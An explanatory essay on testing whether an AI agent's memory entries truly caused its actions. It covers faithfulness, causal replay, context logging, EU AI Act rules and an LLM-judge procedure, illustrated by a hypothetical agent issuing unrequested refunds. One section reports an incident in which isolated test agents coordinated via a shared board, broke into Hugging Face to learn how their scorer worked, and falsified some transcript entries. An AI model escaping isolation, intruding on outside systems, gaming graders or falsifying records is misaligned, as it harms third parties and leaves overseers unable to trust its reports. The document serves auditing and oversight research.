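# Agent memory as an explanation of action, and how to test whether the explanation is faithful

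## What an agent's memory records and what an explanation has to show

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it reads some input, chooses an action such as a call to a software tool, and reads the result. The model keeps nothing between calls, so at each call it has only its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its context, which is all the text it receives at that call. Agent memory gets around this limit by using software outside the model to keep records of past events and place some of them in the context when the agent acts again. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a debugging assistant that, without memory, retries on Monday the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

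Most of these records are readable text, so it is easy to find an entry that fits an agent's action and report it as the reason. The entry may well be the reason, but its text would look the same if it had never reached the model, or had reached it and changed nothing.

The introduction to *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example, separate from the eight runs the paper analyses. A customer asks a service agent about a late parcel, and the agent issues a refund that the customer never requested. There is no error message and the customer may well be happy, but the shop has given money away. The agent's memory contains past refunds that earned high ratings. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) had raised the same concern some months earlier, describing a service agent that comes to associate refunds with good feedback.

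A fuller version of this example is also hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. The agent's memory store holds two entries about refunds. In one, a parcel arrived broken, and in the other, the shop sent the wrong item. Each entry contains the customer's complaint, the agent's refund call with the reason code GOODWILL, and a rating of five out of five. A new customer writes that her parcel was due on Monday and asks where it is. The agent has a tracking tool and a refund tool, and it calls the refund tool.

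### How an entry reaches a decision

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the life of a memory into three operations. Formation turns the by-products of a task (messages, tool results, feedback) into candidate entries, and it selects: it extracts what may be useful later and drops the rest. Evolution works the candidates into the store, where it may merge duplicates, settle conflicts or discard what looks useless. Retrieval takes the store, the agent's present observation and the task, and returns whatever content seems relevant. If $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $m_t$ the retrieved content and $Q$ the task, then the action is

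$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q),$$

where $\pi$, the policy, is in practice the language model with its weights. The middle term can be empty. Some agents retrieve once, at the start of a task, and never again.

Each operation affects what a later reader finds. If formation had kept the ratings and dropped the complaints, the two refund entries would look like praise for refunds in general, and a reader could not tell from them that the customers had received broken or wrong goods.

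Retrieved content must still reach the model's context, and *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) describes two ways it can. The software around the model can insert entries on its own schedule, or the agent can request them with a tool call. The model may receive the whole entry, a search preview, or only the opening lines because a length limit cut off the rest. Delivery therefore means placing a particular text in the context of a particular model call. If the entry was cut off just before the rating, the agent could see that the shop once refunded a broken parcel but not that the customer was pleased.

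The model then reads the context, and the entry is only one part of it. Qian and colleagues treat the action as depending on the entire history available at that step, which includes the standing instructions, the user's messages, the tool results and the agent's own earlier steps as well as the memory. The model's weights also affect the action. A model trained on many customer-service exchanges may lean towards generosity before it reads any entry. Some systems also write new experience into the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) counts this as a form of memory, alongside text in the context, the model's internal activations and external stores, and notes that an experience spread across weights is hard to locate. An explanation that relies on such an experience has no entry to cite.

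Entries also differ in how directly they record events. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish raw experience, the detailed traces of what an agent observed and did, from condensed experience, the summaries, heuristics or lessons distilled from such traces. The two refund entries are raw memory. If a background process, usually another model call, later reduces them to "Customers rate refunds highly," that sentence is condensed memory. It omits the broken parcel and the wrong item. It may also lack a link to the two original entries, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports as a common weakness of existing stores. Zhao and colleagues found that agents' behaviour depends much more consistently on raw experience than on condensed experience.

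A memory store also differs from a run record, which logs the model inputs, outputs, tool calls and results of one run. The store persists across tasks and keeps changing. Du describes a circular dependence in which the agent's decisions determine what enters the store and the store shapes the next decisions, so one bad write can do damage for many steps. Suppose the customer with the late parcel gives the refund five out of five. The agent's store now holds three well-rated refunds. An auditor who opens the store a week later will find all three, and could easily mistake the entry this refund produced for one of its causes. Only the run record can show what the model received when it decided on the refund.

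### Why a refund and not something else

The question "Why did the agent issue a refund?" is incomplete until someone names the alternative. The complete question, which philosophers call contrastive, has the form "Why this action rather than that one?" The answer depends on which alternative is named. The agent may have issued a refund rather than a discount voucher because it has no voucher tool, in which case its memory has nothing to do with the choice. It very likely used the code GOODWILL rather than LATE_DELIVERY because both memory entries contain GOODWILL. The shop's manager wants to know why the agent issued a refund rather than look at the tracking page, and neither of these explanations answers that question.

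At least three causes other than the two memory entries could answer the manager's question. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, may tell the agent to put customer satisfaction above almost everything else, or even to refund late parcels outright. The customer's wording may have prompted the refund, since "was due on Monday" can sound like a complaint, and complaints about purchases often lead to demands for money. The model may also have learned the habit in training. Habit is a serious possibility in general, because Zhao and colleagues trace part of the weak reliance on memory to tasks where what the model already knows is enough. These causes can also combine. If a permissive system prompt allowed the refund and the ratings then led the agent to grant it, an account that mentioned only the ratings would be true but would leave out the prompt, which the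 manager could easily change.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can persuade people without being right about what happened inside the system. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave this distinction its standard form in research on language models. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful explanation of an agent's action names what produced that action.

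To show why faithfulness and plausibility must be kept apart, Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an interpretation of that prediction. The judge takes the interpretation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but false interpretation may be the worst outcome, since a poor one would at least have put the judge on guard. They add that human approval measures plausibility and cannot serve as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell by inspection whether an interpretation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the interpretation.

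An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights show nothing about how the model works.

Memory entries almost always make plausible explanations because they are specific, written in plain language, and retrieved for their resemblance to the case at hand. If an agent grants a refund after retrieving two earlier refunds that were rated well, those entries look like its reason. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting any method as "inherently interpretable" on trust. They cite attention weights, the internal scores for how strongly a model draws on each word, which researchers first read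 as explanations and later came to doubt. The same caution applies to a readable memory store.

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes that explanations serve among people, including learning to predict better, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame, and persuading. A plausible story about ratings can be enough to placate the finance department, but a manager who wants to stop the refunds needs to know the actual cause, because deleting the two memory entries won't stop them if the cause was the system prompt.

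Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", because any interpretation simplifies and so must be wrong on some inputs. They ask instead for ways to judge when an interpretation is faithful enough for a given use. For most shops, an explanation of the refund would be good enough if it named the ratings but left out a small effect of the customer's wording.

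### What it takes for an entry to be a cause

"What in fact produced the action" needs a testable definition. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), provides one. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while the other influences on Y stay fixed. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. For example, a barometer reading falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, so the reading is not a cause of the storm.

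For the agent, X is the content of the entry and Y is the action. Let $c$ be the context from which the agent issued the refund, and $c'$ the same context with the entry altered and everything else in place. The entry made a difference to the refund if

$$P(\text{refund} \mid c) \neq P(\text{refund} \mid c').$$

The definition uses probabilities because models usually pick their output partly at random, so the same context can lead to a refund on one attempt and a tracking update on the next. Suppose the agent would refund in 70 of 100 attempts with the original context, and in 20 of 100 with the two refund entries replaced by notes on another subject. Then the entries together raise the probability of a refund from 20% to 70%. This comparison shows only that this particular refund would have been less probable without the entries. It might still have happened, since the agent refunds in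 one attempt in five without them.

The account also requires us to specify how we would change the entries, which the word "because" leaves unstated. We could remove them, replace them with irrelevant ones, or keep them and change the five-point ratings to one-point ratings. Each change defines a different $c'$, and the answers may differ.

Zhao and colleagues build the same idea into their definition of faithfulness, under which an agent uses its experience faithfully if disturbing that experience changes its behaviour significantly. They apply the word to the agent's reliance on memory, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg apply it to an interpretation. An agent that ignores its memory would therefore be unfaithful in Zhao and colleagues' sense, but the explanation "it acted from habit" would still be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's.

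### Five claims about one entry

People who cite a memory to explain an action may be making any of five claims, and they often move between them without notice.

1. **Stored.** The memory store held the entry when the agent acted.
2. **Delivered.** The entry's text, or part of it, was in the context.
3. **Traceable.** Something specific in what the agent did afterwards matches the entry's content.
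4. **Made a difference.** Had the entry been different, the action would have been different, or less probable.
5. **Guided.** The entry led the agent to the action that its content supports.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes a similar series, from preservation through access and utilization to behavioural effect. The last of these is about whether memory improved the outcome, which suits a study of learning. An explanation doesn't have to show improvement, because the ratings may completely explain the refund even if the refund was a mistake.

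An agent may not retrieve every relevant entry in its memory. The customer asked where a parcel was, so a retrieval step that looks for similar text could well return notes on couriers and delivery times and rank the refund entries too low to include. Someone inspecting the store afterwards would then find refund entries that the model never read.

Delivering an entry may not visibly change the agent's behaviour. The agent might receive both entries and still call the tracking tool. Such cases seem to be common. Xu and colleagues examined 8,000 recorded runs of a coding agent with three memory systems, using a second language model as judge. Of the delivered entries that the judge rated as relevant to the task, between 51.3% and 79.7% went unused, depending on the memory system. "Unused" means that the judge found no sign that the agent had acted on the entry, opened a fuller version of it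 or mentioned it. The judge only read the recordings, and the researchers did not rerun any decision with an altered memory, so an unused entry could still have influenced the agent.

A trace can also overstate how much of an action memory explains. Suppose the new refund carries the code GOODWILL, which appears in the two entries and nowhere else in the context. That is good evidence that the agent took the code from memory. But if the system prompt also tells the agent to refund any parcel more than two days late, the agent would have issued the refund anyway, and the entries explain only the code. A less distinctive match is weaker evidence of memory's influence. As Xu and colleagues point out, when an action agrees with a memory, the agent may have planned the action before it received the memory, or something else in the context may have led to it.

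The easiest step to miss is the one from showing that the entries made a difference to showing that they guided the action in the way the explanation claims. In the example above, the agent gave refunds in 70 of 100 attempts with the original entries and in 20 of 100 with unrelated notes. Suppose we add another version in which both past refunds earned a single point and an angry comment. If the agent took customers' reactions into account, it should refund less often in this version. If it still refunds in 70 of 100 attempts, the entries clearly affect its behavior, but the customers' reactions recorded in them do not. The mere presence of refund calls in the context seems to make another one more likely. The explanation "it refunded because refunds had been rated highly" is then false, even though the entries contain the ratings and made a difference.

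Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) report a similar case in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, which tested robots that move blocks between trays. They gave the same robot controller two different memories and showed it the same scene with each. The two memories called for different choices. At one of the decisions they tested, every pair of actions differed, so memory passed the test of making a difference each time, yet the robot made the same choice under both memories. The result shows that memory can change what a working system does without the remembered events guiding its choice. It doesn't show how often this happens in language-model agents, because the study tested robot controllers.

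A later claim in the list can be true without all the earlier ones, since an entry can make a difference without leaving a trace. The refund entries might make the agent less inclined to investigate even if no word or code in its later actions matches them. Each claim is more specific about the agent's reason than the one before it, and the shop needs to know that reason to choose a fix. If the ratings guided the agent, the shop can note in each entry that the goods were broken or wrong, which gives the agent grounds to treat a late parcel differently. If any mention of a refund has the same effect, such a note will not help, and the shop has to keep the entries out of the context when a customer only wants to know where her parcel is.

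## Establishing what the agent had in front of it

To find out whether a memory entry caused an action, an investigator has to start with what the model received when it chose that action. Neither the memory store nor the chat the customer saw is enough to establish this. The store also holds entries that never reached the model, and the chat leaves out the system prompt, the tool results and the retrieved memories.

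### Rebuilding the context

Suppose the refund for the late parcel took three model calls. In the first call, the model read the system prompt and the customer's message, then looked up the order. In the second, it read the order details, then searched the memory store. In the third, it read the search results, which included the two refund entries, then called the refund tool.

The investigator can work backwards from the refund by rebuilding the input to the third call, which produced it. For each memory entry in that input, the investigator then finds the first call that received it, which Xu and colleagues name the consuming call. Here that is the third call for both entries. An entry can't affect anything the model wrote before receiving it. If the model had already written at the second call that it would refund the customer, the entries don't explain that plan, though they may have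 supplied the code GOODWILL.

The auditor then has to compare the stored entry with the text that reached the agent. Xu and colleagues class an entry's exposure as full when the model's input contains all of it, and as clipped when the input contains only its opening, which must be at least eight characters long to avoid chance matches. In all other cases they class the exposure as unknown and withhold the stored entry from the model that judges the run, because nothing proves that the agent saw it. They also hide labels and confidence scores that exist only in the memory system's own notes. A person reading the store has to take the same care. If the shop's software keeps the five-point ratings in a separate database field and gives the agent only the complaint and the refund call, the agent never saw a rating, even though the auditor can see one.

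Software may number an entry's lines or encode its punctuation before the model receives it, so anyone comparing the stored entry with the model's input has to undo those changes first. Some memory systems return an answer that a model has written from several entries. That answer matches no single entry, and the record may not show which entries were used.

The investigator also has to recover the rest of the input, including any other memories, because something else in it, such as an instruction to refund late parcels, could explain the action.

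Text that the agent read earlier may no longer be in its context when it acts. Contexts have a maximum length, and in a long run the software around the model often deletes old messages or replaces them with a summary. For example, a supervisor may write "check tracking before any refund" early in a long conversation, and the software may delete this message before the agent issues a refund. Someone who reads the whole transcript will then conclude that the agent ignored the instruction, when it was no longer in the agent's context. Xu and colleagues log every deletion and rewrite, then replay them to recover what was visible at a given call. They also keep the deleted steps available to the judge. This is useful because the agent may have written a plan while an entry was visible, and the plan can stay in the context and guide later actions after the entry is gone.

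### Recording at the model's interface

Agent software usually keeps a history of the conversation and builds each request to the model from it. A memory system may add text to the request without saving that text in the history. The history would then show a customer's question followed by a refund, with no sign that the model had read about other refunds in between.

TencentDB Agent Memory, one of the systems that Xu and colleagues recorded, inserts memory through a proxy, a program that passes the agent's requests to the model. The proxy adds three things to every request: a block of general working principles, an index of documents on recurring problems, and a catalogue of procedures from earlier tasks.

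Xu and colleagues place their recorder at the boundary of the model's API, the interface through which other software sends it requests and receives its responses. There, the recorder captures everything the software has inserted into a request, even if nothing else saves it. A recorder placed between the agent and the proxy would log requests before the proxy added the memory text. If the model runs on a provider's servers, even a well-placed recorder can't capture text that the provider adds after receiving the request.

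A captured request is one long input that may not mark which words came from memory. The memory software therefore has to report where it put each piece and supply evidence, such as a digest (a short code computed from the text). The recorder checks this report against the request. Xu and colleagues reject a recording if the evidence is missing or duplicated, or if the memory text appears twice in the same message and they can't tell which copy the report refers to. Because the memory deliveries in a run share the same records, one failed check disqualifies every delivery in that run that they could otherwise have judged. They also separate the agent's model calls from those the memory system makes for its own purposes, such as summarising old conversations. Otherwise an investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had read text that only the memory system's model had read.

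### What a later replay needs

A complete context shows what the agent could have acted on. Testing whether it would have acted differently with a different context requires replaying the run, and the information needed for that is easy to save during the run but often impossible to recover afterwards. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out a protocol for repeating agent runs, lists what to save: the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the parser that turns the model's output into tool calls, the rule for stopping, and the state of the environment. If the agent has memory, the replay also requires a copy of its memory store.

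The exact version of the model matters most, because providers change the models they host. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats the same prompt run a month later as a new experiment. Suppose the shop replays the refund in June without the two entries, and the agent now checks the tracking page. If the provider has updated the model since March, the update may have caused the change. The shop can still run the original and altered contexts side by side on the newer model. This is a valid test of the newer model, but it is evidence about the March refund only if the two versions respond to the entries in a similar way.

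Sampling settings control how the model picks among possible outputs. The best known is temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common when raised. An agent that issues a refund in 70 of 100 attempts at one temperature may do so far more or less often at another, so a replay with the wrong setting can give the wrong rate. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends saving both the settings the operator requested and those the software sent. Its protocol also advises caution about seeds, the numbers that start a random process, because a fixed seed does not guarantee the same output.

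A hosted model can give different outputs for the same input even at a temperature of zero, which should make it always choose the most likely output. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives two reasons. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding them in a different order can change the total slightly, and the details of the calculation vary with how many requests the server handles together. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting at all. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore reports how often the replayed action matches the original. A model on a local machine did replay exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

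The recorded context already includes the results of tool calls made before the refund. If the replay starts earlier or continues past the decision, the agent makes tool calls during the replay. If those calls run live, the courier's page may now show the parcel as delivered, and the agent no longer has a reason to give a refund. Returning saved results avoids this as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. If it makes a new call, there is no saved result to return, and *Replayable Financial Agents* calls for an explicit rule for such cases.

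The runtime in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) also saves the model's responses. It computes a code from each complete request and reuses the saved response when the same request comes up again, so it can rebuild every state of the run without calling the model. This is a good way to confirm what happened, but it can't show what the agent would have done without the refund entries. Removing them changes the request, and the log has no response saved for the changed request.

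A replay that includes the search at the second call needs a copy of the memory store as it stood at the time. Searching today's store could return the entry that this refund produced and push out one of the original results, so the agent would be reading about its own later action. If the replay repeats only the third call, no copy is needed, because that call's input already contains the delivered text. Xu and colleagues note that occasional copies may not be enough, because two snapshots show only the net change between them and miss any entry added and removed in between.

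Finally, the environment includes whatever the agent's tools can change. The customer already has her refund, so a second refund call may fail with a message that the order is closed, and the agent will react to that. If the replay uses the shop's live payment system, the call may instead succeed and pay her twice. The shop needs a simulated copy of its order system, which it must reset before each attempt.

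Tools that advertise replay vary in how much of this they provide. In *NovaFabric*, the "exact" mode reports whether the record contains a fixed software environment and a seed for every call, but doesn't rerun anything. A separate, experimental mode replays runs with altered content. When a user substitutes a tool result in this mode, the new record changes, but the rerun agent doesn't receive the substitute. The mode therefore wouldn't work for testing any memory that the agent obtained through a search tool.

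### Inferring a motive without replay

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's premises and tried to work out why the agents did it, using only records. They describe this work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

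The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them had found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The board worked much like a shared memory store. Agents left findings and requests on it, and others, including some that started days later, read and acted on them. OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts.

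To measure how complete these records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and only the agent responsible for six more. From this they estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. Most transcripts were missing small parts, some because an agent's computing environment had reset and others because the record stopped early.

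An earlier set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. The investigators first thought the recurring name PHASEONE referred to a stage in a joint project. They did not learn until their third visit, when they had the larger set, that PHASEONE was an agent that had directed much of the other agents' work.

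The investigators also had to reconstruct part of the order of events, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. They estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the estimates against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. A nine-hour error could make a message sent after a decision appear to have prompted it.

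In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified entries. Anyone who relies on a run record should therefore check whether the agent could write to it.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and three people could not read them in six days. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The analyst agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues also found that the analyst agents often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. This bias is particularly damaging in a study of motives, because the agent's own account of itself can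 be mistaken for an independent finding.

The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer, the program that would grade the agents' tasks, rather than to steal answers. An AI analyst labelled the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89, an assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. When the analyst had to name one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. The investigators were right to write "seemed", because they thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart and they had no time to check the labels in detail.

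A replay could have strengthened the conclusion, but the investigators could not query the research model that had powered about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI calls HPIM. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access to it either. So nobody could take an agent that had received an assignment from another agent, remove the assignment from its context, and see whether it still joined the attack. The transcripts can show that an agent joined after receiving an assignment, but not that it would otherwise have stayed out. One researcher also mentioned that the models' training had included collaboration with other agents in some settings, which might explain why agents took requests on the board as instructions. Transcripts would not record a cause of that kind, because it would be in the weights.

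### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one rule about logs and another about explanations, both for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that can put a system in this class, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A shop's refund agent probably wouldn't be high-risk, but an agent that assesses loan applications for a bank could well be.

Article 12, as adopted, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it once it is in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. For a lending agent, it doesn't mention the model's full input, the memories delivered to it or its sampling settings.

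Article 86 gives people the right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played in the procedure that led to a decision about them, and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the organisation based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except for systems that help run critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

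An amending regulation of July 2026 delayed the timetable. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 12 is in section 2, so the logging duty for the bank's agent starts then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices that already have their own EU safety rules. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I.

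It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so it seems to apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postpones section 1 of Chapter III, which sets the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The right may therefore be of little practical use before December 2027.

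A log can satisfy Article 12 without showing what caused a decision. Suppose the bank's agent recommends refusing a loan, and its log contains the time, the application number, the model version, the tools it called and the recommendation. The agent had also read a memory entry about an earlier applicant with the same employer who failed to repay. Unless the log includes this entry, nobody can establish later that the agent received it. Even if it does, the bank still doesn't know whether the agent would have approved the loan without the entry. Article 86 requires the bank to tell the applicant the main elements of the decision, but it prescribes no method for identifying them. The bank might cite the applicant's low income, which is in the file and sounds reasonable, even though the agent would have approved someone with the same income and a different employer.

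## Finding signs of memory use in a recorded run

An investigator often can't rerun the agent, because the provider has retired the model or nobody saved the state of the agent's tools. The investigator can still use the recording to compare what the agent did after it received a memory entry with what it knew and planned before. Xu and colleagues turned this comparison into a procedure called MemUse. A second language model, the judge, reads the recording, and fixed rules limit what it may conclude.

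### Content the agent already had

A refund that matches the two entries is no evidence of memory use if the system prompt already tells the agent to refund late parcels. MemUse compares each entry with its prior context, which is everything in the model's input at the call that first received the entry, except the delivered text. This includes the system prompt, the customer's messages, tool results and any other memories still in the input. The judge also reads the agent's earlier steps, since the agent may have chosen an action before the entry arrived. An earlier source competes with the entry only if it states the same specific fact or instruction for the same purpose. For example, the instruction to refund late parcels would compete, but a system prompt that only lists the refund tool would not.

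With that instruction in the prompt, MemUse would credit the two entries only with the code GOODWILL, which no earlier source supplied.

The judge's instructions include an example in which only the agent's earlier steps vary, while the entry and the action stay the same. The entry states that a function should wait between retries, and the agent then adds a wait. If the agent had already planned to add one, the entry gets no credit. If the agent had only asked whether the retries needed a wait, the entry's influence is undetermined. If it had only printed the function's code, the entry gets the credit. In a shop without the instruction about late parcels, the verdict would likewise depend on whether the agent, before reading the entries, had decided on a refund, wondered about one, or written nothing about refunds.

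### Which later actions an entry can claim

Memory systems often deliver the same text repeatedly. TencentDB Agent Memory, for example, inserts its blocks into every request. MemUse groups repeats while an earlier copy is still visible, and the judge rates each group once. In the experiment described below, this reduced 109,059 deliveries to 20,703 groups. Excluding groups that were empty or only repeated visible text left 15,271 for the judge.

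An agent may also act on an entry many calls after reading it. MemUse gives each entry a credit window, the range of steps whose actions it can credit to that entry. The window opens at the first call that received the entry and normally stays open until the end of the run, but it closes earlier if a fuller version of the same entry arrives. Suppose a search shows the agent a preview with only the customer's complaint, and the agent then opens the whole entry, which includes the code. MemUse then credits the agent's later actions to the full entry instead of the preview. A later copy gets no window if it adds nothing to text the agent can still see, and MemUse continues to credit the original.

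The window stays open even if the software deletes the entry from the context. The judge also considers consequences that appear after the window closes, if the action happened inside it. For example, a coding agent might make a change inside the window, and a test might expose a fault in that change 20 steps later. The judge takes that test into account.

### Five ratings for each entry

The judge rates every entry on five points. The table shows how they apply to the entry about the broken parcel, assuming the system prompt already includes an instruction to refund late parcels.

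| Rating | Possible values | Likely rating of the broken-parcel entry |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | true, false | False: the entry concerns refunds, but a broken parcel is a different problem from a late one |
| Accuracy | corroborated, uncontradicted, contradicted | Uncontradicted: this recording has no evidence about the earlier order |
| Novelty | novel, confirming, redundant, undetermined | Novel: nothing in the prior context described that order |
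| Influence | acted on, selected, referenced, none, undetermined | Acted on, for the code GOODWILL |
| Observed effect | improved, no effect, harmed, undetermined | Undetermined: the run ended before anyone checked whether the code was right |

The relevance rating could go either way. An account of another case is relevant if it describes a shared cause or an action that applies to the present case, and a judge could argue that a refund is such an action. The influence rating doesn't depend on the relevance rating, because an agent can follow irrelevant guidance.

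An entry is "selected" if the agent used it only to open a fuller version, and "referenced" if the agent mentioned it without acting on it. An entry is "acted on" if an action uses a specific detail that only the entry supplied, if the agent drops a recorded plan right after the entry is delivered and does what the entry specifies, or if the agent names the entry as its reason.

A specific detail is the strongest of these signs. A change of plan is weaker, because the same call may have returned something else that prompted the change, such as an order record showing that the parcel was lost. When the agent names the entry as its reason, the judge relies on the agent's own account, which may be wrong.

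A rating of "none" means only that the judge found no sign of use.

### Checking the reading and deriving the verdict

After reading only a few steps of a run, a judge model can claim that the agent never used an entry. MemUse's software records which files the judge opened in full and rejects an answer if the judge hasn't done the required reading. The judge must read every step in the credit window before reporting that the agent did not use an entry. To credit an action, it must cite a step inside the window and have read all the sources visible in the prior context. It must read to the end of the run before rating the effect. Search excerpts don't count as reading, and the judge must leave the rating undetermined if its reading is incomplete.

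Fixed rules then give each group of entries a label. The group is negative if the agent acted on any entry in it and harm followed. Otherwise it is positive if acting on any entry helped, and unresolved if the effect of some action remained unknown or the judge's reading was incomplete. Everything else is neutral, including ignored entries, previews that led the agent to open the full text, and actions that made no difference. The refund entries would be unresolved. The rules check for harm first so that a helpful entry can't mask a harmful one delivered with it.

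### What 8,000 coding runs showed

Xu and colleagues tested MemUse with three memory systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real problems in 12 Python projects. The agent worked through the tasks in a fixed order, so that memories from earlier tasks could help with later ones. MemGovern supplied a fixed collection of cards that summarise discussions and repairs on GitHub. Mem0 extracted memories from the agent's conversation after each task, and TencentDB built up working principles and procedures. The researchers used two configurations of Mem0 and one of each other system. The agent went through all the tasks four times with each configuration, for a total of 8,000 runs. The researchers added 2,000 runs without memory.

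Success rates were about the same with and without memory. The agent solved between 72.65% and 73.35% of the tasks with memory and 72.95% without it, and the four individual passes without memory ranged from 71.8% to 75.0%. These rates can't distinguish memory that had no effect from memory that helped and hurt about equally.

The judge's ratings suggest that most of the memory had no visible effect. Depending on the configuration, an average of 71.5% to 98.6% of the entries in a group were irrelevant to the task. Most of the relevant entries went unused. Redundancy explains only part of this, because about half or more of those unused entries contained something new to the agent. An unrelated conversation benchmark, also called *MemUse*, found a similar gap. One system answered 78.8% of direct questions about remembered facts correctly but brought up only 7.9% of those facts in conversation.

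About 75% of the relevant entries for TencentDB went unused, but this figure is hard to interpret because almost half of the relevant entries were copies of a single block of general working principles. The agent received this block in 1,996 runs and, according to the judge, acted on it in nine. A competent agent already follows general advice such as running the tests before finishing, so MemUse counts such advice as used only if a specific detail links the action to the entry. The principles may have had little effect, or an effect that this method can hardly detect.

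The judge found that the agent acted on 714 of 172,194 entries. Acting on them helped in 421 cases, hurt in 16 and made no difference in 64. The effect was undetermined in the other 213, almost 30%. For 51.8% of the 714 entries, the first action the judge credited to the entry came after the step in which the agent received it, and for 11.1% it came at least five steps later. An investigator who checks only the agent's next action would miss many of these uses.

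A task's outcome is a poor guide to whether memory helped during the run. Of the 383 runs with beneficial use and a test result, 89 (23.2%) failed. In one, a card led the agent to fix how a mathematics library tests for subsets, but the agent left a related error unfixed despite the card's advice to fix that too. Five of the 16 runs with harmful use succeeded. In one, the agent followed a procedure written for a different bug and spent several steps in the wrong part of the program before finding the right one.

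An entry's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether it helps. The evidence contradicted only three of the 16 harmful entries, and ten entries with contradicted claims still helped, for instance because testing a wrong fix revealed the real fault.

For most changes in outcome, the judge found no memory use that could explain them. In 71 runs, the agent with memory solved a task that it had failed in all four runs without memory, and the judge found beneficial use in only six of these. In 87 runs, it failed a task that it had always solved without memory, and the judge found harmful use in one. Chance probably accounts for most of these cases, since any two passes without memory also differed by about 18 tasks in each direction. But memory could have influenced some of them without leaving a sign, and the recordings can't show how many.

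### How far to trust the judge

Xu and colleagues did not measure whether their judge agrees with people, and they do not report judging the same recordings more than once. The closest thing to a repeat is in their appendix: the software rejected the judge's answers for 949 of the 15,271 groups and returned them for correction. The first answer was readable for 809 of these groups, and the judge changed at least one rating in 17 of those 809 groups. This is weak evidence of consistency, because the judge was continuing the same conversation and could see its earlier answer.

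The two Mem0 configurations give a rough idea of the noise. One let the agent share memories between projects, but the agent never requested this in 3,997 searches, so the two worked alike in practice. The judge found 121 acted-on entries in one and 160 in the other. The agent's randomness may explain the difference, though the judge's inconsistency may also have contributed.

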